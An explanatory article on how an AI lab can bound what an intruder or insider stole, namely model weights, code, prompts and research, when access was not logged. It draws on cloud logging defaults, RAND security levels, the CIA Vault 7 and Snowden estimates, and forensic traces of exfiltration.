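# Estimating what was stolen from an AI lab when access was not logged

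## Why a theft can go unrecorded, and what it means to bound it

Estimating an unrecorded theft means working out what an intruder or dishonest employee took from an organisation when no record shows which files they read. Intelligence agencies and companies in trade-secret disputes have had to do this. AI companies, or labs, now face the same problem because nearly everything that makes them valuable is digital: the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which let whoever holds them run it), the code, the prompts that steer the model and the research results behind it. Copying any of these leaves the original in place, so checking for missing files won't reveal the theft.

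A case usually starts when a security team finds something suspicious, such as a stranger who has been using an employee's login for six weeks, or a researcher who plugged in an unfamiliar drive on his last day before leaving for a competitor. The board, the lawyers and perhaps a government agency then want to know what was taken. With a complete log of which account read which file and when, the team could at least start from a list of files. Often it has no such log, or one that goes back only a few weeks, and the best it can offer is a range for how much was taken.

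### The two ends of the range

*Reachable material* is everything the suspect could have read with the access they had. *Copied material* is the part that left the lab's control; security people call moving it out without permission *exfiltration*. *Surfaced material* is stolen material that somebody has since seen outside the lab, whether on a file-sharing site or on a laptop that the police seized. Nobody can copy what they cannot reach, and a stolen file cannot surface unless somebody copied it first. So:

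surfaced ⊆ copied ⊆ reachable

The lab wants to know what the thief copied, but it can observe only what has surfaced and what was reachable. The surfaced material gives a lower bound, the least the thief can have taken, and the reachable material gives an upper bound, the most the thief can have taken.

In an invented case, an intruder has a login that can open three checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved at different points in training), one code repository and 400 internal documents. A year later, two of the documents appear online. The lab then knows that the intruder took at least two documents and at most everything the login could open, including the checkpoints. That range is correct but nearly useless, because it covers both an embarrassing leak and the loss of the company's main product. The CIA had a similar problem after a theft in 2016, when its upper estimate of what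 was taken was well over a hundred times its lower one.

If nothing stolen has surfaced, the lower bound on what was taken is zero. That is little reassurance, because a thief who wants to use a model quietly has good reason to keep it hidden.

Both bounds can also be wrong. The lower bound assumes that the surfaced item came from this theft, but it may not have, because users have often coaxed chatbots into reciting their hidden instructions, and two labs can arrive at the same research idea independently. The upper bound assumes that the lab has correctly identified everything the intruder could reach. An intruder who finds a password in a shared document can reach more than the original login could. The lab also has to include every file that the login could open on any day of the six weeks, even if someone has since moved or deleted the file or changed its permissions.

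Most of an investigation goes into narrowing the range. Investigators can raise the lower bound if they find *traces*, by-products of ordinary computing such as timestamps or device records, that show someone copied a particular file. They can lower the upper bound if they know the network's total *egress*, which is all outgoing data, legitimate or not. For example, a one-terabyte file cannot have left whole over a connection that carried 50 gigabytes. Without either kind of evidence, the lab cannot narrow the range.

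### Reading and copying are different events

A complete access log would narrow the range a great deal but not eliminate it, because the log records only that a file was read. An engineer who loads a file to run a test and a thief who loads it to keep a copy can leave identical entries.

The log may also stop too early. According to IBM, which investigates breaches for other companies, cloud file services such as Microsoft's SharePoint and OneDrive keep detailed records of who viewed, copied, moved or downloaded a file, but those records end once the file is on somebody's own machine. If the person then packs it into an archive and uploads it somewhere else, only a record on that machine would show it.

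Other thefts never produce a suspicious read. A server that runs a model holds the weights in its memory, so someone who controls the server can take them from there, and the storage log will show only the server's own routine load. An attacker can also steal a duplicate, which even a perfect log of the main copy would not record. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect model weights, lists 38 routes an attacker could use to get at them, and one is an extra copy that the lab guards less well than the main one.

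### Why the record is missing

The most common reason a theft goes unrecorded is that nobody switched the log on. IBM found that organisations rarely have file-level records before their first large theft, and attributed this mostly to their not knowing that the logging was off.

Labs that rent cloud storage start from the provider's default settings, and none of the three big providers logs reads of stored files by default. Amazon Web Services (AWS) classifies fetching a stored file as a "data event". According to AWS's *Logging data events*, the logging service records these events only if the customer asks for them, and AWS charges extra. Even then, they do not appear in the event history, where an administrator might well look first, so AWS's *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear* advises querying the stored logs directly. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*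 describes one log of configuration changes, which customers cannot turn off, and another of reads, which stays off until someone enables it. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, the same default holds for every Google Cloud service except parts of BigQuery, a data-analysis product. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, records reads of stored files in "resource logs", which it collects only after the customer sets them up, according to Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor*.

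Providers do this to limit the volume of logs. IBM points out that a single connection between two machines produces a few log entries, while copying tens of thousands of files could produce tens of thousands, and someone has to process and store them all. Windows leaves file-level logging off for the same reason.

A lab with a competent security team will have changed these settings wherever it keeps its flagship weights. Logging is more likely to be off in a storage folder that an engineer set up for a one-off experiment and forgot, with a checkpoint still in it. Even when logging is on, the log can be incomplete. When a signed-in user downloads a file through a browser outside Google's own console, Google Cloud removes the user's email address and network address from the entry, so an investigator can see that the file was downloaded but not who downloaded it.

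Logs also expire. Google Cloud keeps its read logs for 30 days unless the customer sets a different period. GitHub, where many companies keep their code, holds most events for 180 days, but GitHub's *What are audit logs?* gives only seven days for Git events, which include downloads of whole repositories. Companies that run GitHub on their own servers can choose the period and can also leave Git events out of the log. GitHub warns that events older than the limit are permanently deleted from the disk. IBM recommends keeping logs for at least 90 days, but according to RAND, the majority of the most skilled intruders stay in a network for years before anyone notices. A lab that discovers an intruder after a year, and had not arranged to send its logs to more permanent storage, can examine only the last week of repository downloads and the last month of file reads.

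A log may also fail to show who was responsible. Programs that train and run models sign in with service accounts, which belong to a job rather than a person. If ten engineers can start that job, the log identifies the account but not which of them used it. Restrictions on sharing accounts are among the most basic measures on RAND's list, but a lab can require staff to use separate logins and still let many of them act through the same pipeline.

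Intruders can also delete records. The deletion may itself set off an alert, but IBM notes that by then the data has probably gone.

Weights pose an added difficulty because machines read them constantly. Every server that runs a model loads the weights when it starts, and so do jobs that test the model or train it further. If 500 servers restart in a day, the log will hold 500 legitimate reads of the full weights, and a thief's read from the usual service account will not stand out. To find it, the team would have to match every read to a job that needed the weights, which requires keeping records of the jobs as well.

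IBM's investigators can usually work out from the surviving evidence how an intruder got in and moved around, and even how much data left, but often not what the data contained. The company may then have to assume that the intruder took everything the compromised accounts could open.

### From a terabyte to a sentence

How much evidence a theft leaves depends heavily on the size of what was stolen. A lab's assets differ in size by a factor of about a billion, even without counting ideas.

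A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) takes about 1 terabyte at 8 bits, or one byte, each. A *quantised copy* stores the numbers less precisely, for example at 4 bits each, which takes 0.5 terabytes. The model usually works almost as well, so an investigator who looks only for full-size transfers can miss the theft of such a copy. A checkpoint from the middle of training may be several times larger than the finished model, because it often includes extra data needed to resume the run. RAND counts the size of weights as a help to defenders. Sending a terabyte over a line of one gigabit per second takes over two hours, and the thief needs somewhere to store it. Traffic totals can therefore be good evidence about whether weights were stolen even when the read log is gone, provided that the lab measured traffic at the outer edge of its network and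 nobody physically removed a drive.

Code is far smaller. A repository runs from megabytes to a few gigabytes, so copying one out can go unnoticed among the traffic from a day of video calls. Engineers also download whole repositories as part of the job. The investigator often knows from the start that the suspect had a full copy and has to find out whether it went anywhere else, which means examining laptops, drives and personal accounts more than the lab's servers.

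A system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model before any user's message, takes up a few kilobytes. It fits in an email or a photograph of a screen, so the volume of data leaving the lab's network is no evidence of whether the prompt was stolen.

Someone may be able to steal a research result without copying a file. "That training method stopped working at scale" is one sentence, and a rival who hears it might save months. Similarly, RAND says a model's architecture, the design of the network before training, is much harder to protect than the weights, because many more people need to know it and an engineer can memorize it. People can also overhear results. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to a Reuters article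 that The Indian Express carried in November. If the charge is right, no access log could list anything the device picked up, because it never passed through a file server.

A lab can sometimes rule out the theft of its weights while having almost no evidence about whether its ideas were stolen. Reporting the loss as a range in bytes makes it easy to assume that the finding about weights also covers ideas. Four hundred research memos may take up less than a thousandth of the space of a checkpoint and still be worth more to a competitor that already has a good model. An estimate should therefore list the kinds of material as well as their volume.

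### Insiders and outsiders

An outsider has no legitimate reason to be on the network, so their presence alone is a sign of wrongdoing. Once the lab has identified the stolen login, it can treat everything the intruder did with it as hostile. The material within reach is whatever that login could open, plus whatever the intruder could open with any further access they gained. The lab often doesn't know when the intrusion began. If the earliest surviving log already shows the intruder at work, the intrusion may have started a day or two years earlier, and the upper bound has to allow for the longer period.

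An insider's access is legitimate. A researcher who opened 2,000 files last month may have been preparing for a project or for a new employer, and the log would look the same in either case. Investigators need further evidence, such as signs that she opened files unrelated to her work or transferred data to a private account. She can also usually reach much more material than an intruder could. That material covers years of employment and includes a good deal that the lab wanted her to learn and that she will still know after she returns her laptop.

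An outsider with an employee's credentials falls between the two. The Indian Express reports that Hacktron AI, a security firm, said three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees in July 2026 and gained access to some internal systems, including OpenAI's main code repository. The researchers shared their findings, and OpenAI thanked them. If they had been thieves, some of the evidence might have looked like employees reading their own company's code.

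### What the security levels ask for, and where the labs stand

RAND, a US research organisation, drew on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels for AI systems. Each level specifies which attackers a system should be able to stop and includes all the measures from the levels below it. The table shows the parts relevant to whether a theft of weights would leave a record.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds by way of records and monitoring |
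|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | An access log or audit trail |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Logs of all sensitive interactions; tracking of copies of the weights across the network |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Continuing review by people; automatic detection of unusual behaviour; frequent checks for signs of a break-in; decoys |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Protection of the logs in hardware; alerts on odd patterns in the logs; a hardware limit on how fast data can leave |
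| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervised physical access for everyone |

Even the lowest security level, meant to stop amateurs, calls for an access log, so a lab with no record of who read its weights would not meet it. A level 2 lab has the log but is not required to keep reviewing it, and hardware protection, which makes the log harder for an intruder to alter, is required only from level 4. Level 2's threat model also excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

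On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two unnamed people, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately replied, according to the Reuters story in Daily Sabah. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* gives more details from the newspaper's report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic had acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were not enough against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and said it did not think any leading developer had yet reached that standard. It told the newspaper that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights.

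Anthropic's concession is better evidence than the unnamed sources, since a company has little reason to understate its own security. The exact rating calls for more caution, because RAND warned that judging which real systems meet a given level is difficult and even controversial, and it did not intend the levels as a formal standard. If the rating is roughly right, both companies should have logs of access to their weights. It is unclear how closely they watch insiders and whether the logs would survive the kind of intruder that level 4 is meant to stop.

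The rating is much less informative about code and research, because RAND built the levels around the theft of weights. The best public account of how code and research were kept is the Reuters article in The Indian Express, which draws on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The code's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, the workplace messaging service.

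OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories under strict access controls, and that the main repository contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. Both accounts can be true, and together they suggest that an ordinary engineer could have reached a great deal of material, but not the weights.

In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, then its leading model. The company said the hacker got only into Slack channels open to all staff. If that is right, it sets an upper bound on the theft that excludes the weights. But the bound excludes little of OpenAI's research, because the company kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub.

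## The case for assuming that everything within reach was taken

When a lab cannot tell which files a thief copied, the most cautious estimate is the upper bound, which counts every file the thief could have opened as stolen. Someone can recommend this estimate without believing that the thief took everything, because the case for it depends on how much harm it would do to overestimate or underestimate the theft.

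Suppose an intruder may have read a document containing the passwords to a lab's servers. The lab should change the passwords even if it thinks the intruder probably missed that document. Changing them unnecessarily wastes an afternoon, but if the intruder has them and the lab leaves them in place, the intruder can return later and steal the model weights.

Waiting for proof is a poor alternative because the most dangerous thieves are the least likely to reveal what they took. An activist usually wants people to see stolen secrets, and a criminal may put them up for sale, but an intelligence service has no reason to publish them. It can run a stolen model or read stolen research without the victim knowing, and publicity would only prompt the victim to act.

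### How likely a theft has to be

Let *p* be the probability that the thief took a particular item, *C* the cost of responding, and *L* the loss if the theft was real and the lab ignored it. Ignoring the possibility costs *pL* on average. Responding costs *C* whether or not there was a theft, assuming for now that it prevents the whole loss. So responding is cheaper when

*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

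Suppose responding to a suspected theft means a loss of 1 unit and ignoring a real theft means a loss of 50. Responding is then the better policy whenever the probability of theft is above 1/50, or 2%. For 100 incidents, each with a 10% chance that the theft was real, responding to all of them means a loss of 100 units. Ignoring them all means a loss of about 500, because about ten of the thefts would be real. If the chance were 1%, the loss from ignoring them all would be only about 50 units, so ignoring them would be better.

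With a threshold of one in fifty, investigators can include a file on the list without showing that the intruder probably took it. Anyone who wants to leave it off has to show that the chance is lower than that, which is hard to do without an access log.

### A rule that presumes a breach

US health-privacy law works in much this way. The rule is in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, under *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*. If somebody acquires, accesses, uses or discloses a patient's information in a way that the law does not permit, the hospital or insurer responsible for it must presume a breach. It can escape that presumption only by demonstrating a "low probability" that the incident compromised the information. Its assessment has to cover at least four factors:

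- what the information was, including how easily someone could work out which patients it described;
- who used it or received it;
- whether that person actually acquired or viewed it;
- how far the organisation has since reduced the risk.

The organisation has the burden of proof. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), in its *Breach Notification Rule*, tells organisations to keep the assessment on file if they decide not to notify anyone. They may also skip the assessment and notify the patients. The earlier 2009 standard was more lenient. According to Bloomberg Law's *New HIPAA Regulations*, an organisation could stay silent if the incident appeared to pose no significant risk of harm.

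A missing log matters most for the third factor. A hospital with a complete log may be able to show that nobody opened a file, while one without it has to find other evidence or send the letters. The burden therefore falls on the organisation that failed to keep records, which seems fair and gives it a reason to start keeping them.

The rule is narrower than a presumption that everything within reach was taken. It applies only after a prohibited access or disclosure, so an intruder's ability to open a record does not by itself trigger it. It also exempts information the organisation had properly encrypted, and it is meant to determine whom to notify, not how much was stolen. It covers patients' information and not model weights, but a lab could adopt the same presumption for its own files. The rule gives no figure for a "low" probability, and *C*/*L* would be a sensible threshold.

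### What the CIA could and could not rule out

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had hacking tools from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. That October a CIA task force concluded, in its *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), that an employee had stolen them in the spring of 2016, about a year before the agency noticed. If the thief had been working for a hostile state that kept quiet, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It thought the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems, which operational units ran separately from the main office network.

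The tools were on a software development network called DevLAN, where nobody monitored what users did and the servers kept poor audit records. The task force estimated that the employee took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, equivalent to between 11.6 million and 2.2 billion Microsoft Word pages. The upper figure is about 190 times the lower one.

The public version of the report does not explain where either figure came from. Schneier on Security's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* (2020) quotes a *Washington Post* article saying that several of the report's pages were missing or redacted. In the remaining text, the task force wrote only that it was making "educated assumptions" about the scope and timing of the loss, partly because there was no effective monitoring.

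The lower figure seems far too large to be the size of what WikiLeaks had published. A witness at the later trial said that the zip files he downloaded from WikiLeaks came to about 1.4 gigabytes, according to a transcript in *The FBI Downloaded CIA's Hacking Tools Using Starbucks WiFi* (2020), from the national security blog emptywheel. The task force judged that WikiLeaks had all the data from two systems on DevLAN, a code repository called Stash and a collaboration site called Confluence, so the lower figure may be the size of those two systems. The upper figure may be the size of everything the employee could have opened, but both explanations are guesses.

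The range came from early in the investigation, and the CIA later became more certain, according to emptywheel's *The Other Things the Press Missed by Ignoring the Schulte Prosecution* (2020). Evidence at the trial of Joshua Schulte, the employee, suggested that he had copied a months-old backup file and had tried to make sure a terabyte of data transferred properly. If that terabyte was the stolen material, the upper figure was 34 times too high. Still, the theft cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison*. A loss that large gave the agency good reason to prefer an overestimate to an underestimate.

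Even so, the task force did not assume that WikiLeaks had everything. DevLAN also had a "Gold folder", which held the final versions of all the tools and their source code. The task force judged with "moderate confidence" that WikiLeaks did not have it, for three reasons. The folder was better protected than the rest, and at several terabytes it was harder to move. WikiLeaks had also published older material from Stash, even though newer versions in the Gold folder would have been easier to exploit.

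The argument relies on what WikiLeaks published, so it works only when the recipient publishes material. If the files had gone to a foreign government instead, the CIA would have had no releases to study. Even if WikiLeaks never had the folder, someone could have copied it and passed on only part of what they took, so the judgement does not show that the folder was safe.

### Working out what was within reach

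Finding out what a stolen login could open sounds like looking up one entry in a table. In practice a lab has to build the answer in steps:

1. List the files that the account can open by its own permissions.
2. Add the files open to every group the account belongs to, and to every group that contains one of those groups.
3. Add everything inside the folders on the list, because a permission on a folder normally passes down to whatever is in it.
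4. Search all of this for stored credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Add the accounts that they unlock and repeat the steps for each, until no new account appears.
5. Do this for every day of the intrusion, carrying forward any credential that the intruder could have found earlier.

A hypothetical contractor's own permissions cover 40 documents. As a member of a testing team, she can open another 600 documents and a code repository. The team belongs to a research group that can open a folder of 9,000 more documents. A settings file in the repository contains a key to a storage area that holds three checkpoints. Someone who steals her login can reach 9,640 documents, the repository and the checkpoints, although her manager may think she has access to only 40 documents.

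Inherited permissions expand access without anyone deciding to expand it. Suppose six engineers put an old checkpoint in a subfolder. Two years later, a manager gives the whole research group access to the parent folder so they can read meeting notes, and 300 people can now open the checkpoint. Permissions also tend to accumulate because employees complain when they have too little access but may not notice when they have too much.

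The last step is easy to get wrong because a key that the intruder found on day 3 may still work on day 20, even if someone deleted the file containing it on day 4. The lab also has to reconstruct the permissions in force at the time from backups or a log of permission changes. Such a log may survive even if nobody recorded reads, as with Google Cloud's log of configuration changes. The lab can leave out encrypted files if the intruder could never have reached the decryption key.

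Assuming that everything within reach was taken can produce a large estimate, as it does for the CIA's DevLAN network. The CIA task force found that users shared administrator passwords, the agency had not compartmented most of its sensitive cyber weapons, and old data stayed available indefinitely. An ordinary user could probably reach most of the network and years of its history. The same weaknesses make it harder to identify the thief. ITPro's *CIA Vault 7 leak blamed on "woefully lax" attitude to cyber security* reports that Schulte's lawyers argued hundreds of staff and contractors could have opened the same files because protection was so weak.

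### What the Snowden figures counted

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, began downloading classified documents in bulk in July 2012 and flew to Hong Kong the following May. Over that time he gained access to more material, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). He used his systems administrator privileges to search colleagues' network drives, and he asked several co-workers for their credentials and opened material that his own account could not. In March 2013 he got a new job with access to still more documents. An investigator who checked only his original account's permissions would have missed much of this access.

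Snowden's case also produced the most famous estimate of this kind, and officials and politicians have used at least four different verbs to describe what he did with the documents. In March 2014 officials believed that he had "accessed" as many as 1.7 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NSA chief's legacy is shaped by big data, for better and worse* (2014). James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, lowered the estimate to about 1.5 million. The House committee's report says in one place that Snowden "removed" more than 1.5 million documents and in another that he "stole" them.

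However, Keith Alexander, who had just retired as head of the NSA, said that nobody really knew what Snowden had taken, because "we don't have an accurate way of counting". In the interview, reproduced in The Intercept's *Keith Alexander Unplugged* (2014), he said the agency could count only "what he touched, what he may have downloaded", which came to more than a million documents.

If Alexander was right, the official figure was not a count of copied documents. It probably wasn't a count of everything within reach either, because a systems administrator can open many files that he never touches. However, Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had said "we assume that he took" the documents, and Barton Gellman (2016) understood him to mean every document that Snowden could reach. Most likely, investigators counted the documents that Snowden's searches and download tools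 had touched, and then assumed that he took them all.

One detail in the committee's report fits that reading. The 1.5 million excludes 374,000 blank documents that Snowden downloaded from an Army message system. Emptywheel's *Working Thread*, a critical commentary on the report, puts the blanks at a fifth of the total. Snowden had no reason to pick out blank documents, so a large part of what he took must have come from automatic bulk downloads. The committee thought that even Snowden probably did not know everything he had.

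Journalists objected mainly to the assumption being reported as fact. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Lie About Edward Snowden Just Won't Die* (2014) criticised Reuters for repeating, without challenge, that Snowden was "believed to have taken" 1.7 million documents. Gellman, one of four journalists who received archives from Snowden, wrote that senior intelligence officials had repeatedly said they could only surmise the number. James Bamford, who writes about the NSA, thought 1.5 million probably "reflects reality", but stressed in Newsweek's *How Much Did Snowden Take* that both official figures were estimates.

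Other figures were much smaller. Glenn Greenwald, another of the four, at first suggested 60,000 to 70,000 documents, according to Techdirt's *NSA Still Has No Idea How Many Documents Snowden Took*. Alexander said in 2013 that Snowden had shared between 50,000 and 200,000 with reporters, according to TIME. These figures are consistent with the official one, since Snowden could have taken many more documents than he handed over. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to fewer than 1,500 of the 1.5 million documents, or less than 0.1 percent.

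Gellman had a stake in the argument, and so did the committee, which was making a case against Snowden. Alexander's account deserves the most weight because he had no wish to play down the theft and had run the agency that did the counting. The committee also changed its wording. In its September press release, *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016), it accused Snowden of "stealing 1.5 million classified documents". By December, in *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), it gave the figure as "an estimated 1.5 million".

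A lab could easily make the same mistake by writing "the intruder stole the checkpoints" when it means "we are treating the checkpoints as stolen" as a precaution. The lab may have to defend the first statement in court, and someone who sees only the summary of an investigation may not notice the difference.

### When the list is too long to use

A lab that treats everything as stolen still has to decide what to deal with first. US agencies took different approaches to this after Snowden. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents to find the greatest damage that their loss could have done. The rest of the intelligence community sorted them into three tiers. The first tier held documents that had appeared in the media, and the second held documents that forensic evidence indicated Snowden would have collected along with them. The public version of the House Intelligence Committee's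 report does not describe the third. Damage was assessed only for the first tier, and the committee complained that the intelligence community had no plans to assess the vast majority of the documents.

Emptywheel called it "very significant" that the review had stopped there. Officials may have doubted that an adversary had the remaining documents, or decided that reading them all would take too many resources. Either way, they were no longer treating every document as equally likely to have reached an adversary.

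The cost threshold can help set priorities, but only if the lab makes at least a rough estimate of *p* for each kind of material. Without one, a large enough *L* justifies almost any response. If losing the weights would be 10,000 times as harmful as responding, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and a lab might have to respond even when nothing suspicious has happened. *C* can also be much larger than it first appears. A lab that tells its government that a rival state has its best model may set off decisions that are hard to reverse if the warning turns out to be wrong.

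The calculation so far assumes that responding prevents the whole loss. That is nearly true of passwords and access keys, because a stolen key is useless once the lab replaces it. It is also roughly true of a machine that an intruder may have tampered with, because the lab can rebuild it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, rebuilt the systems it had doubts about after a 2026 break-in. It is not true of stolen weights, because the lab cannot recall a copy or disable it.

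Assuming the worst is most useful when the remedy is inexpensive and effective. If responding prevents only a fraction *e* of the loss, the condition becomes *p* > *C*/(*eL*). With the cost still at 1 and the loss at 50, if responding to a theft of weights would prevent only 5% of the harm, the threshold rises from 2% to 40%. A lab that puts the chance of theft at 10% should replace every credential within the intruder's reach, but it may have no reason to pay for an expensive response to the possible theft of its weights.

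Someone who favours the assumption can reply that the lab should reduce what is within reach before any theft. The CIA task force recommended dividing up knowledge, tools and people, and enforcing strict need-to-know access to its most dangerous tools. Its findings support this approach, since it thought WikiLeaks did not have the Gold folder partly because that folder was better protected. A lab can also restrict some employees more than others. Krebs on Security's *When Security Takes a Backseat to Productivity* (2020) recommends more compartments for the employees who could otherwise become a serious security liability.

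In the invented contractor's case, the lab could have kept her team out of the research folder and the storage key out of the repository. The thief could then have reached only the repository and 640 documents, with no checkpoints. Assuming that everything within reach was taken would have produced a much shorter and far less alarming list.

Compartments cannot help with a theft that has already happened, and one shared administrator password can defeat them. They also slow people down. The CIA task force blamed the lapses on a culture that too often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security, and many AI researchers would defend those priorities. Restricting access to weights slows work the least, because most employees can use a model without being able to copy the file. Restricting access to research results slows it much more, because they are valuable to a lab largely because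 its researchers can read each other's work.

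## The case for counting only what traces on machines show

A list of everything the thief could reach depends on the lab's permissions and hardly at all on what the thief did. The list would be the same for two people with the same login, even if one copied a whole research folder and the other only read his email. To tell them apart, investigators need evidence of what each did, and most of it is on the machines they used.

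People who favour this approach count a file as stolen only when a trace supports the claim. Their best argument is that somebody else can check the result. A second examiner can look for the same record on a copy of the disk, and the suspect can offer an innocent explanation for it. A suspect who is told only that she could have opened a file has no specific evidence to rebut, so it would be unfair to dismiss or prosecute anyone on that basis alone. Prosecutors in insider cases have often relied on traces.

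The resulting list is also short enough to use. If a lab finds 40 documents in a suspect's archive, it can quickly ask the people who wrote them what a competitor would learn from each one. It might never get through 9,640 documents this way.

Much of the evidence comes from records that an operating system keeps for routine functions, such as recovering from a crash or reopening a window where the user left it. The system keeps many of these records by default, so they often exist on a machine where access logging is off.

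### Reading, staging and leaving

A thief usually has to read the files, gather them in one place and then move them out, and investigators need separate evidence of each step. They call the second step *staging*, and it often involves compressing the files into a single archive.

Suppose a researcher opened 900 documents in her last week at a lab. Investigators find the remains of a deleted 2-gigabyte archive that held 400 of them, and a record that her browser sent 2.1 gigabytes the same evening. The lab can say that she opened 900 documents and put 400 of them in an archive. Those 400 probably left the lab, because the size and time of the upload match, although she may have uploaded an unrelated file. The lab has no evidence that the other 500 left.

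The table lists the main traces, with the most that each can show.

| Place | Trace | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | File-system journal | Someone created, renamed or deleted a file at a certain time | Whether the file left the machine |
| Laptop | Record of opened folders | An account browsed a folder, which may no longer exist | Which files the person read |
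| Laptop | Record of attached devices | Someone connected a particular drive | What they copied to it |
| Laptop | Archive, or its remains | Which files someone staged together | Whether the archive left |
| Laptop | Sync client's own database | Which files went to a cloud account, and whose account it was | Who downloaded them from there |
| Laptop | Network totals for each program | How much data left, and roughly when | What the data contained |
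| Server | Command history | What someone typed while using an account | Whether the command worked, and who typed it |
| Server | Job scheduler's records | Who started a program, when and on which machines | Which files the program read |
| Server | Snapshots and backups | What the files and their timestamps looked like earlier | What happened between one snapshot and the next |
| Cloud | Billing lines and request counts | An unusual number of reads, or an unusual amount of outgoing data | Which files, and who read them |

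A sync client is a program, such as Dropbox, that copies a folder on the laptop to an online account. Its database is some of the best evidence that files left, because it can record both the file and its destination. Most other traces are evidence that someone read or staged files, or they show that data left but not which data.

### What investigators recover from a laptop

IBM's *Disk forensics to uncover exfiltrated file details* tests several of these traces on a mock theft, in which an attacker takes 5,000 files from a company's shared drive, packs them into archives and deletes them. When Windows deletes a file, it marks the space as free but keeps the file's entry in the drive's master index until it reuses that entry. The investigators recovered about 2,000 of the file names from that index, along with their timestamps. They also found leftover output from the compression program,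 which gave the names, locations and sizes of files it had packed.

An investigator who reported only the names in the index would have put the theft at 2,000 files, 40% of the true number. This was a single demonstration, so the percentage may not carry over to real cases. An investigator in a real case might recover less, because IBM knew what it was looking for.

In IBM's *Memory forensics to uncover exfiltrated file details*, a search of the computer's memory for relevant file names returned over 80,000 matches. Some names appeared more than ten times, so there were fewer files than matches. The investigators also reconstructed the command the attacker used to pack files into an archive, including its password. If the archive survives on the disk, investigators can open it with the password, which IBM considers the most accurate way to establish which files the attacker staged.

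The contents of a machine's memory are lost when somebody switches it off, which people tend to do when they notice something odd. Other traces last longer, but not indefinitely. According to IBM, file-system journals may go back only a few days on a busy machine. Modern solid-state drives also make it harder to recover deleted files.

Records of attached drives can last much longer, but they are less precise than they look. *From USB Insert To Data Exfiltration* (2025), a practitioner's guide, warns that the time one common tool shows for a device is when Windows last updated that entry, which may not be when anyone last used the device. Windows also clears some of these entries after major updates, so the list may be incomplete, and even a perfect list would show only that someone plugged in a drive.

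Windows also keeps a database of how much each program uses the machine. Baggett (2025) explains in *SRUM-DUMP Version 3* that the database covers up to 30 days and includes the amount of data sent over each network. The technical publisher Packt describes the figures as hourly totals for each application. In Baggett's invented example, a malicious program runs at two in the morning while the laptop sends 500 megabytes over the office wireless network. He treats the match as confirmation that the program stole intellectual property. The match is good evidence that 500 megabytes left the laptop while the program was running, but the database doesn't record what the data contained.

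If investigators obtain the drive a suspect copied files to, the timestamps may help show which files were copied. *Exploratory Analysis of File System Metadata for Rapid Investigation of Security Incidents* (2020) notes that a file created on a machine starts with all its times the same, whereas a copied file usually keeps an older time from the original. This depends on how the person made the copy. Thierry and Müller (2022), in *A systematic approach to understanding MACB timestamps on Unix-like systems*, found that the standard Linux copy command gives the new file fresh times by default. A widely used Linux file manager keeps the original modification time but rounds it slightly, and the rounding can show which program made the copy.

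### Servers and cloud accounts

Many Linux servers keep a list of the commands that each account has typed. If the list includes a command that packs a research folder into an archive, investigators know what somebody tried to do. By default the list often has no times and holds only a limited number of commands. It also leaves out whatever a program did without anyone typing. The job scheduler's records are more useful for that, because they show who submitted each program and where it ran on the machines that a lab's engineers share. Investigators need these records to tell a thief's read of the weights from the legitimate ones.

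Cloud providers charge for outgoing data and often for each read request, so a bill can contain evidence even when the read log was off. Suppose a retired checkpoint that nobody normally touches is stored as 400 files, and the bill for March shows 412 read requests and 1.1 terabytes of outgoing data. The lab can conclude that somebody probably downloaded the checkpoint, but not who. Companies also keep bills for years, long after a 30-day log has been deleted.

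The same 412 requests would not be noticeable in a folder that gets millions of reads a day. A billing line may also cover all of the lab's storage folders, depending on how the lab set up its account. Request counts are also an unreliable measure of how many files were read, because download software often splits a large file into many requests.

Examining each machine closely is slow. IBM describes a recent ransomware case in which the attacker sent data from nearly two dozen machines to several cloud storage sites. It says that close examination makes sense for a few machines but becomes expensive for many unless much of the work is automated. An investigation may therefore miss a trace because nobody examined the machine that held it.

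### Detecting a bulk copy from timestamps

Copying a folder often creates no separate record on the computer that held the original. In *Detecting Data Theft Using Stochastic Forensics*, Grier (2011) found a way to detect the copying from the pattern of timestamps across the whole folder. The name "stochastic forensics" comes from the statistical physics of gases, where individual molecules are unpredictable but large numbers of them behave regularly.

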